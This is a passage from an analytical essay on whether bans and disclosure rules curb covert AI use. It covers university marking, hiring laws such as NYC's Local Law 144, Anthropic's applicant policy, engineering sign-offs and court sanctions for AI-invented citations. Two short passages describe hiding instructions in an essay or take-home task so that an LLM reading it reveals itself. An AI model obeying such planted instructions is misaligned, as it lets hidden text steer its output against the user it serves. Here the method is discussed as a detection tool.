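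The same approach could reduce violations of AI rules that come from confusion, which is common. Stephenson and Armstrong report that many students feel their universities are not keeping pace in providing guidance, and Leah Kaufmann, an academic at ACU, told the ABC that the right thing to do is "not always clear" to staff either. A tutorial would do less for students who know that the rules forbid them to submit an LLM's essay. Dee and Jacob's students may have plagiarised because they didn't know how to paraphrase or cite, whereas students who have an LLM write their whole essay usually do so deliberately.

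These experiments all predate ChatGPT. The nearest equivalent for AI rules is ICML's randomised trial of its ban on reviewers.

### When the marker uses AI

Markers face the same temptation as students. Marking 100 essays at 20 minutes each takes a lecturer more than 30 hours, and an LLM can produce a mark and a page of feedback for each essay in seconds.

England's exam regulator, Ofqual (2026), says that AI "must not be the sole marker of any component", including coursework. This is because Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who makes judgements, a definition quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Gateway, which awards qualifications, says the rule also binds schools and colleges that mark their own students' work. Ofqual doesn't regulate the marking of university degrees.

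Ofqual staff wrote in Tes that AI is "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, though it is promising for training markers and checking their work. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told FE Week that AI makes mistakes, invents things and reflects biases when it marks. Under the same rule, students must acknowledge any AI they use and must not claim its work as their own.

Whether a teacher has broken the rule depends on how "sole" is interpreted. A teacher who reads an essay, decides on a mark and then compares it with an LLM's has obeyed the rule. One who asks the LLM first, skims the essay and approves the suggested mark has arguably obeyed it too, but the judgement may be entirely the LLM's. Both teachers could submit the same mark and comments, so the awarding body can't tell which of them made their own judgement.

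Nobody has a reliable figure for how often markers hide their use of AI. *Anthropic Education Report* (2025) analysed about 74,000 conversations between higher education staff and Anthropic's LLM, Claude. In nearly half of the conversations about grading, staff handed most of the task to Claude. This suggests that some educators delegate marking, but it doesn't show how many do or whether they told their students.

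Students usually find out by accident that a professor has used AI to mark their work. *The Professors Are Using ChatGPT, and Some Students Aren't Happy About It* (2025), an article by Kashmir Hill in *The New York Times*, describes a student at Southern New Hampshire University who found part of a ChatGPT exchange in a professor's comments on her essay. The professor had given ChatGPT the marking criteria and asked for some "really nice feedback".

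Without such a slip, a student has very little evidence that a marker used AI. In another of the OIA's cases, an MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic to be useful, and that a detector had flagged some of it as AI-generated. The university denied that the marker had used AI and attributed the style to a standard template. The OIA rejected the complaint because it was reasonable to trust the marker's account over an unreliable detector. It could not consider the quality of the feedback, which was a matter of academic judgement.

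That decision follows the principle that a detector score alone proves little, which also protects students from weak accusations. But a university that suspects a student can ask for drafts or hold an oral exam, while a student who suspects a marker can't. AI use in marking is also harder to detect, because feedback is often only a few sentences long and a mark out of 100 contains no wording. Students normally see only their own feedback, so they can't notice that 60 classmates received the same phrases.

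Students do have one advantage because they supply the document. A student could hide an instruction in an essay telling an AI to use a particular phrase, as ICML did in papers, and then check the feedback for that phrase. But the university might well treat this as an attempt to manipulate the mark, and punish the student instead of the marker.

There are very few public reports of markers being punished for covert AI use. Markers have so little chance of being caught that those who still read students' work themselves do so mostly out of conscience.

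## Can bans on undisclosed AI work in hiring?

Employers and applicants can both use AI covertly in hiring. An employer can have software rank applicants without telling them, and an applicant can have an LLM write the application or supply answers during an interview. Employers who hide their use may face fines, while applicants risk losing the job.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Programs that rank CVs or score recorded interviews could qualify.

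An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, although discrimination laws might.

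The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess, but a general notice on the jobs section of its website is enough.

Many uses of AI fall outside these duties. As the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached by other means. A recruiter who gives an LLM's ranking the same weight as their own reading of the CVs doesn't have to tell anyone. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools count, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gave a score.

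### Large fines and little enforcement

Small fines can add up quickly. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, an employer pays $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and the total has no cap. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could therefore owe between $182,500 and $546,500.

Suppose obeying the law costs an employer $20,000 a year. By Becker's calculation, a fine of $182,500 would deter violations if the city punished more than 11% of violators, and a fine of $546,500 would deter them if the city punished more than about 4%.

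The city has relied mainly on complaints to find violators, but applicants seldom know they have anything to complain about, because they get the same email whether a program or a recruiter rejected them. The city asks complainants for the tool's name and type, but an applicant would normally learn that a tool exists only from the notice that the employer failed to provide. Recruiters and software suppliers know more, but they have little reason to report their own employer or customer.

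In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline were misrouted and never reached the agency. The agency checked the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

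These figures give a rough estimate of an employer's risk. If a quarter of complaints reach the agency and its staff recognise one violation in 17, a valid complaint has about a 1.5% chance of being upheld. The expected fine for a year of violations would then be about $2,700 to $8,000, well below the assumed $20,000 cost of obeying. If only one violator in ten attracted a complaint, the fine would have to exceed $13 million to deter violations. The real chance of a penalty may be higher, because people can also complain online and some of the 17 problems may not have been violations. But no plausible increase in the fine would have made up for such weak enforcement.

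Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all the bias audit reports that employers had published under the law by early November 2024 and found 44. That seems very few for a city of more than eight million people, but it doesn't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, is named after this problem.

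An employer that posts an audit also takes a risk that one posting nothing avoids. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination, and the agency can find any mistake in a published summary. The 17 potential problems were all at companies that had posted something. Like wrongful punishment, this risk narrows the gap between what a violator and a compliant employer can expect to lose.

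The chance of being caught may now be rising. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes an agency with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. If the agency inspected employers without waiting for complaints, it would act more like a tax authority, and the Danish audits suggest that this could change behaviour even if the fines stayed the same.

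### Newer laws in America and Europe

Other governments have adopted similar duties, but most of these have not yet taken effect.

| Place | Start date | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Employers must give notice of AI use in employment decisions |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, and an explanation after an unfavourable decision |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, if the tool decides without human involvement |
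| European Union | 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems, which include some hiring tools |

The Illinois amendments also prohibit discriminatory uses of AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The European rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a week earlier postponed them by 16 months (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

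Colorado's law partly addresses the weakness in New York's. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an employer that rejects an applicant with significant help from an automated tool to explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used, and can request a human review where this is commercially reasonable. Employers must keep records of their compliance for three years. An applicant who receives these details would know enough to make a useful complaint. But an employer that hides its use of AI will send an ordinary rejection, so the explanation mostly helps applicants whose prospective employers already obey the law.

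The penalties are also easier to avoid. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties, and until 2030 employers will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can take them to court. An employer that can wait for a warning and then comply has little to fear from a first offence, however large the fine. The attorney general can skip the warning if the employer broke the law repeatedly or knowingly. Most covert use is presumably deliberate, but the attorney general must show that.

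The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. The Chamber asked for another year to comply, but the start date had not changed as of 20 November, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many employers it has allowed to correct a violation. New York's law had no such reporting requirement when the Comptroller's staff looked for figures.

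California's rules apply only if a tool replaces human judgement. They don't cover an employer if someone who understands the tool's output reviews it along with any other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. This test, like Ofqual's rule that AI must not be the sole marker, depends on people being honest about how carefully they reviewed the output.

### What an applicant stands to lose

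Job applicants have more to gain from covert AI use than peer reviewers, who save a day's work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, the study of university applications mentioned earlier, found that AI-written essays were common and that applicants were penalized for them. Job applicants have similar reasons to want help with a short piece of writing that could change their lives.

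An employer can reject an applicant it catches, withdraw an offer, or refuse to consider the person again. Rejection is a weak deterrent because it takes away only a job that the applicant probably wouldn't have got anyway. Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance of a job without AI and a 10% chance with it. If the employer catches and rejects a proportion *p* of covert users, the chance with AI falls to 0.10 × (1 − *p*). Covert use therefore improves the applicant's chances unless *p* is at least 50%. If AI raises the chance only from 5% to 6%, that threshold falls to about 17%.

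Blacklisting adds a further penalty, but one employer can't make it very large. With *p* at 5%, the applicant whose chances double has a 9.5% chance of the job by cheating and 5% by being honest. To cancel that advantage, the harm from being blacklisted would have to equal 90% of the value of the job. An applicant who might apply to the same employer twice more, with a 5% chance each time, would lose only about 10% of that value. The threat works better on people whom AI helps only slightly. If AI raises the chance from 5% to 6%, the harm needs to equal only 14% of the job's value, which it could for an applicant who hopes to try that employer several more times.

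Withdrawing an offer can hurt applicants much more, because by then they may have resigned from another job or turned down other offers. Employers can also discover the problem after hiring. A programmer who passed a coding test with an LLM's help and can't do the work without one may not last long in a job that requires unaided skill. This check is slow, but it catches the people employers most want to avoid. It won't catch someone who is good at the job and only had an LLM write the covering letter, but that person has done the employer little harm.

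### Employers can afford to be wrong

Employers have less reason than universities to worry about false accusations. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, 100 of them with an essay pasted from an LLM, and the employer rejects everyone a detector flags. If the detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, the employer wrongly rejects about four of the 400 honest applicants and still has 396 to choose from. These mistakes barely affect the employer, but any of those four applicants might have lost a job they needed.

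Applicants rejected for suspected AI use would probably never find out why. A student accused of cheating can usually see some of the evidence and appeal, but an employer can reject an applicant without mentioning AI. Secret rejections also do little to deter AI use, because applicants can't tell them from ordinary rejections.

Colorado's law might reveal some of these cases. A text detector that helps an employer reject applicants seems to fit the law's definition of automated decision-making technology, because it produces a score or classification that affects the decision. If so, the employer would have to give each rejected applicant an explanation. The employer could argue that the law's exemption for fraud prevention applies, and whether it does may depend on the attorney general's rules or a court ruling.

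An employer can avoid having to prove that an applicant used AI by judging the application on its merits. A letter that any of 50 applicants could have sent is weak, whoever wrote it, and the employer can prefer one that describes specifically what the applicant has done.

### Why Anthropic relaxed its ban

Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to forbid applicants to use AI at all. Its application forms said "please do not use AI assistants during the application process", as 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* reported in early 2025. In May, according to Fortune (2025), applicants ticked "Yes" or "No" to the policy, then answered "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words. The company wanted to see their interest in the job and how well they communicated without AI.

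By July, Anthropic had changed its policy. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) invites applicants to draft their CV and answers themselves and then have Claude refine them. They may also use Claude to research the company and practise for interviews, but not to invent experiences or write their answers from scratch. They still may not use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says otherwise.

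The company says it made the change because its staff use Claude every day and it wants people who are good at working with it, a reason unrelated to detection. Fortune (2025) reported the same explanation from the company's guidelines. An employer whose staff write with AI learns less from an unaided writing sample than a university learns from an exam.

The new rule also drops a ban that would have been hard to enforce. Answers of 200 to 400 words are about as long as the peer reviews that Saha and colleagues tested, so an employer with a total ban could probably have used Pangram to catch many applicants who pasted in a whole AI-written answer, but few who used AI only to tidy their own. Applicants who obeyed the ban would have gone without help that others were getting undetected.

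Under the relaxed rule, Anthropic asks applicants to write the first draft themselves, but an applicant could ask Claude for a draft and then rewrite it, and the finished answers might look much the same. The ban on invented experiences is easier to enforce, because an interviewer can ask about a project on the CV and a former manager can say whether it happened.

Anthropic has kept its ban at the stages where it wants to measure unaided skill. In a live interview, an applicant has only seconds to consult an LLM before the pause becomes awkward, but over video the interviewer can't see a second screen. Meeting in person would make covert use much harder, but the applicant or the interviewer would have to travel.

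A take-home test is more exposed to covert AI use, since the applicant works alone for hours and the result may decide who gets an interview. Employers could borrow ICML's method, because they supply the document that an applicant would paste into an LLM. They could hide an instruction in the task, such as one to give a variable an unusual name, and look for that name in the code. But a blind applicant's screen reader might read the instruction aloud, and an applicant who took it for part of the task would appear to have cheated. Employers would therefore need to ask applicants why they used the name before rejecting them.

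Anthropic also tells applicants how it uses Claude in hiring. Claude drafts job descriptions, interview questions and messages to candidates, transcribes interviews, and identifies people to approach. Local Law 144 would not require notice of that last use, because the law covers only people who have already applied for a particular job. Anthropic says it does not let Claude make hiring decisions, but applicants can't check this any more than Anthropic can check who wrote their first drafts.

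## Do signatures and professional penalties keep AI use in check?

A sign-off makes a named person answerable for a piece of work, even if nobody knows whether that person used AI. If a bridge calculation is wrong, the engineer who signed it has to answer for the mistake, whether the engineer, a trainee or an LLM made it.

### What a signature covers

American engineers call this responsibility "responsible charge". In North Carolina, engineers must have full professional knowledge of the work they certify, direct it throughout and be able to answer questions about it, according to training slides from the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026). NC Construction News' *Law* explains that they may now take responsible charge of work by subcontractors as well as employees. The state's licensing board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, applies the same principle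 to AI. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) make engineers completely responsible "regardless of the degree of AI assistance" and require them to keep their calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs to show that they were in charge.

The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered the case of an engineer who produced design documents with AI drafting tools and reviewed them only "at a high level". The board saw nothing wrong with using the tools, but concluded that such a light review fell short of responsible charge and was unethical. It also found that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it.

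Responsible charge therefore covers how engineers work as well as what they produce. An engineer who skims an LLM's design and signs it breaks the rule even if the design is sound. But when the design is sound, nobody has a reason to ask how carefully the engineer read it, so this part of the rule is as hard to enforce as a ban on covert AI use. The records North Carolina requires would help only if somebody asked to see them.

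Medicine has a similar rule. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, adopted guidance in 2024 that holds doctors responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. A doctor who signs a patient note drafted by an LLM is responsible for its contents.

In American aviation, after maintenance, the person who approves an aircraft for service signs the record and adds their certificate number. Federal rules forbid fraudulent or intentionally false entries, and someone who makes one can lose their certificate. These rules long predate LLMs and apply no matter how the person produced the false entry.

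There is little evidence on how often people in these fields use AI without approval, and the best comes from medicine. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners in early 2024 and found that one in five had used ChatGPT or a similar tool in clinical practice. Some had used it to write notes after appointments and others to suggest diagnoses. The survey doesn't show how many broke a rule by doing so. For engineers who sign designs and mechanics who sign maintenance records, there seems to be no published figure. The Melbourne and KPMG survey, in which 44% of employees who used AI admitted using it against the rules, covered every kind of job.

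### False signatures before AI

Aviation had severe penalties for false signatures long before AI, but they did not prevent one of the worst American air accidents of the 1990s. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the fire to oxygen generators in the cargo hold. These canisters produce oxygen for passengers' masks by a chemical reaction and become very hot when triggered.

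SabreTech, a maintenance company, had removed the expired generators from other ValuJet aircraft. Its work cards told mechanics to fit a plastic safety cap on each unused generator to prevent it from going off by accident. The company had no caps in stock, but mechanics signed the cards anyway, certifying that they had done the work. One inspector told the NTSB that he knew the caps were missing, but signed after hearing that someone would deal with the problem in the stores department. The generators, described as empty in the paperwork, then went onto Flight 592 in cardboard boxes.

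A mechanic who knowingly made a false entry risked losing their certificate and, under federal law, up to five years in prison. But anyone who signed had good reason to expect that nobody would check. The work was also behind schedule, and SabreTech had to pay under its contract for each day it delivered an aircraft late. A penalty for delay was therefore nearly certain, and much more likely than punishment for a false signature.

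Anyone could have found the error by opening a box. The NTSB blamed SabreTech, and also blamed ValuJet for not properly overseeing its contractor. The inspector's signature was supposed to be an independent check on the mechanics' signatures, but he relied on other people's assurances, so it added almost no protection.

Most maintenance records are presumably honest, partly because mechanics fear for their licences and partly because they don't want anyone to die. But the accident shows that a signature and the threat of prison can both fail when someone under pressure expects no one to check. An engineer who lets an LLM write an inspection report is in much the same position as the mechanic who signed for the caps.

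### What courts have found

Court filings provide the best measurements of how professional penalties work when people use AI, although they are not safety-critical. Lawyers sign what they file, anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, and the opposing side has good reason to do so.

The problem became well known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies of the cases, they supplied more text from ChatGPT. In June 2023 the judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, set up this database to record court decisions that deal with invented citations and other false material from AI.

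A researcher who tracks AI hallucinations in legal filings had recorded 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026). Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted the American cases that involved lawyers: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

The heaviest penalties have grown too. A federal judge in Oregon ordered two lawyers to pay $110,000 in fines and fees in a case that, as ABA Journal reports, the judge called "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". A Florida case led to an award of more than $85,000 in legal fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In 2026 courts and tribunals also stopped several lawyers from practising:

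- In May, a federal judge in Alabama barred a lawyer from practising in the district for misusing AI and destroying the evidence, as reported in Mealey's' *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’ By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026).
- In June, a US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.
- In July, a Canadian tribunal suspended a lawyer for six months. She had cited three cases that did not exist and then misled the court about how she prepared the document, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026).
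- In September, an English tribunal struck off a foreign lawyer who had used false AI citations to defend himself against disciplinary charges. Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, explains that the charges followed a criminal conviction, so AI was probably only part of the reason.
- In November, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of errors, as So (2026), in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, reports.

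Most penalties are much lighter. Of the 587 cases involving American lawyers that Vaquill counted, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*.

The share of cases that lead to a penalty also seems to have fallen, based on the figures for American courts in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, although Langham (2026) describes "an ongoing crackdown" there.

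| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with false AI material | 524 | 668 |
| Cases with a financial penalty | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Cases referred for discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

People without a lawyer, whom courts often treat more gently, made up about 60% of cases in both years, so they don't explain the fall. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties. Judges may also have become used to a problem that shocked them in 2023.

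For many lawyers, the damage to their reputation is probably worse than the $3,000 penalty. The judgment is public and clients can find it with a quick search, whereas conferences issue desk rejections in private.

### What rising and falling counts can show

The number of cases rose steeply while courts were handing out sanctions, which could mean that the sanctions failed. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn suggests that a "ruinous" fine might be needed to get lawyers' attention.

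But the count depends on how many lawyers use AI, how often they fail to check its output, and how often somebody notices. Suppose that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, that 5% contain an invented case, and that courts catch a tenth of those. The database gains 50 entries. Two years later, lawyers file 100,000 such documents, only 1% contain an invented case, and courts catch 30% of those. The database gains 300 entries, six times as many, even though the error rate has fallen by four-fifths.

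AI use in law has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking citations against court records.

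Charlotin's own searches have also become more thorough, and others are counting cases too. In February 2025 the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases. By October 2026 his list had 100 entries (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), though he warns that some are only suspected to involve AI. Lawyers or law firms account for 18% of the entries, and people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose, account for 64%. This doesn't prove that the threat to lawyers' licences works, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

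More recently, the quarterly count has started to fall. Charlotin lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to 23 November. The fall will shrink as he finds older cases. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the added cases must date from before October. Even so, 117 cases in less than eight weeks is a pace of about 200 a quarter, well below the earlier figures.

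Sanctions may have contributed to the fall, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools, which invent fewer cases. Errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. Somebody has to read a real case to spot a false summary of it, whereas a clerk can spot an invented case just by searching for its name.

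### Punishing the error instead of the AI use

England's leading ruling shows how a court can punish a lawyer without establishing that they used AI. The High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two sets of false citations. In the first, a trainee barrister's claim on behalf of a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI. An earlier judge could not tell whether she had, but still ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators.

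In the second, a solicitor's witness statement relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented ruling was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The court accepted that the solicitor hadn't known about the false citations, but referred him to his regulator because he should have checked. It held that lawyers have a duty to check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research.

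The court considered a heavier punishment for the barrister. It reasoned that she had either invented the cases on purpose or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. But it decided not to start contempt proceedings because some of the facts would have been hard to settle, she was very junior, and others may have failed to train and supervise her properly.

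The two punishments require different evidence. The court could show that the barrister had failed to check her citations just by searching for the cases. Convicting her of contempt would have required proof of what she knew, because carelessness isn't enough. In an earlier case described in the same judgment, a judge "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" decided against contempt proceedings because he doubted that any court could be sure the people involved knew a citation was fake.

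American courts and regulators have taken the same approach. Nebraska's Supreme Court held that its existing rules cover fictitious citations "whether through generative AI or not", according to Vaquill. An official quoted in Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* says the fault is failing to confirm that a document is accurate, "regardless of the tools used". Charlotin's database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of its 587 American lawyer cases. Most of those cases would have been difficult to prove under a rule against using particular tools.

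A duty to check also covers tools that lawyers might reasonably trust. Research systems built for lawyers gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time in tests published in 2025, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer systems are probably better, but a firm that banned ChatGPT and approved one of the tested systems could still have filed invented cases.

Courts weaken the incentive to conceal AI use because they do not treat the use itself as an offence, and several have rewarded lawyers who admit to it when an error is found. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark about the lawyers it suspended. The Alabama and Canadian lawyers lost their right to practise partly for trying to hide what they had done. Under a total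 ban, someone who confesses to using AI gives the institution the proof it lacked.

The rule doesn't protect independent judgement, though. A lawyer might let an LLM choose the whole line of argument and still file a brief that complies, as long as the lawyer checks that every case is real. If the argument is poor, the client may lose without learning why. This may be acceptable in court, because the judge decides the case and the other side can answer the argument. It would be less acceptable in peer review, where the conference asked for the reviewer's own opinion.

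### Someone has to look

Invented references are just as easy to check in science as in law, but far more of them get through. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were AI inventions. Journals and the websites that host unpublished papers had caught only a fraction. Authors put their names to their papers, so a signature alone can't explain why courts do better. A more likely reason is that lawyers have opponents who are paid to find their mistakes. (Nobody has audited court filings on this scale, so the real gap between the two is unknown.)

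Courts have strengthened this incentive by making lawyers who file false citations pay for the work of finding them. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their false citations, according to Bloomberg Government. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer owed nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use. A larger payment gives opponents more reason to look for false citations, so the chance of detection may rise with the penalty. The New York judge had also imposed case-ending sanctions, which can harm a client who did nothing wrong.

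Even in court, several people in a row can sign off on false citations. In a Georgia murder case, a prosecutor's brief opposing a new trial contained false AI citations, which then appeared in a court order and again in the appeal. Mealey's *District Attorney, Assistant Sanctioned For Fake Citations In Georgia Murder Case* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court barred the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. The people who handled the citations after the first brief seem to have assumed that someone had already checked them, much as the SabreTech inspector did. The law centre in the *Ayinde* case had never routinely checked the citations it received from barristers.

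Courts don't always punish every lawyer who signs, either. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. That may be fair, but other local lawyers can infer from it that signing a brief without reading it is less risky than writing one.

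### When the error appears only after an accident

An opposing lawyer may spot an invented case in a court filing within weeks, but an error in a bridge inspection may stay hidden for years, possibly until the bridge collapses.

The chance of being punished for skipping a check is the chance that the work contains a serious error, times the chance that somebody discovers it, times the chance that the authorities then punish the person who signed. A signature mainly increases the last of these. The table uses invented figures to show how much the first two matter. It assumes that skipping the check saves one day and that conscience plays no part.

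| | Court brief | Bridge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that unchecked work contains a serious error | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that somebody discovers the error | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that the person who signed is then punished | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of punishment | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Penalty needed to outweigh one day saved | 40 days | 4,000 days, or about 11 years |

A court can impose a penalty as bad as losing 40 days. Losing 11 years of a career is close to the most that any profession can impose, and delay weakens the penalty. If the inspector cares about each year only 70% as much as the one before, a punishment ten years away has about 3% of the force of an immediate one. It would have to equal nearly 390 years to match an immediate loss of 11.

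Better AI reduces the first figure in the table. This makes the work safer on average but weakens each person's reason to check. If an LLM's inspection reports contain a serious error one time in 1,000 instead of one in 100, an inspector who signs them unread is a tenth as likely to be punished. The remaining errors are then more likely to get through.

By the time of an accident, the person who signed may have retired or died, and their employer may have closed. Many people may have worked on the job and blame one another. After the ValuJet crash, prosecutors charged SabreTech and three of its employees. One employee fled before trial. A jury acquitted the other two and convicted the company on several counts, but an appeals court upheld only the conviction for failing to train its staff. Even after 110 deaths and a thorough official investigation, nobody who had signed the cards received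 the severe penalties for false records.

It could be even harder to reconstruct who used AI. An investigator can test a piece of steel years later, but by then an engineer's chatbot history may be gone, and the report may contain no sign that an LLM wrote it. The records that North Carolina tells engineers to keep would help, if the engineer kept them. Industry guidance is looser. The ACEC's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), from a trade association of American engineering firms, suggest only that firms "will likely want to include human editing", such as a review by the person in responsible charge.

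Severe penalties can also discourage people from correcting a false sign-off. American airlines run programmes that let staff report their own safety mistakes with little fear of punishment, but these exclude deliberate false records. The exclusion makes sense, since an amnesty could encourage people to sign for work they hadn't done. However, it gives a mechanic who regrets a false signature a week later a strong reason to say nothing, even though the aircraft is still flying and somebody could still make the check.

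## Does requiring disclosure work better than a ban?

A disclosure rule lets people benefit from AI without hiding it, and it helps readers judge how much of the work to credit to its author. But someone who falsely denies using AI is as hard to catch as someone who breaks a ban, because the evidence in both cases is the finished document. Researchers who took part in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often saw disclosure as an "honour" system, since nobody could verify the statements. New York's Local Law 144, which applies to employers, has the same weakness.

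The main advantage of disclosure is that people gain less by hiding. Under a ban, a reviewer who uses an LLM covertly gains the day's work it saves. Under a disclosure rule the reviewer can save that day openly, so hiding only avoids the cost of declaring, such as a lower opinion of the review. Let *t* be that cost, measured in days like the benefit *b*. If nobody is wrongly punished, and the institution punishes a violator with probability *q*, a penalty *F* deters hiding when

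*qF* > the smaller of *b* and *t*.

If declaring LLM use loses an honest person more time than the LLM saves, they don't use one, and the rule works like a ban. When the LLM saves one day (*b* = 1) and the chance of punishment is 5% (*q* = 0.05), a ban needs a penalty of more than 20 days. If declaring loses only a tenth of a day, a disclosure rule needs a penalty of just over two days. By this reasoning, a disclosure rule never needs a heavier penalty than a ban with the same chance of punishment, and it needs a much lighter one if declaring loses almost no time.

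### Few authors declare AI use

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) is the largest study of journal policies. It covers the policies of 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find, 27 banned AI, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. Comparing journals with and without policies is therefore almost entirely a test of disclosure rules.

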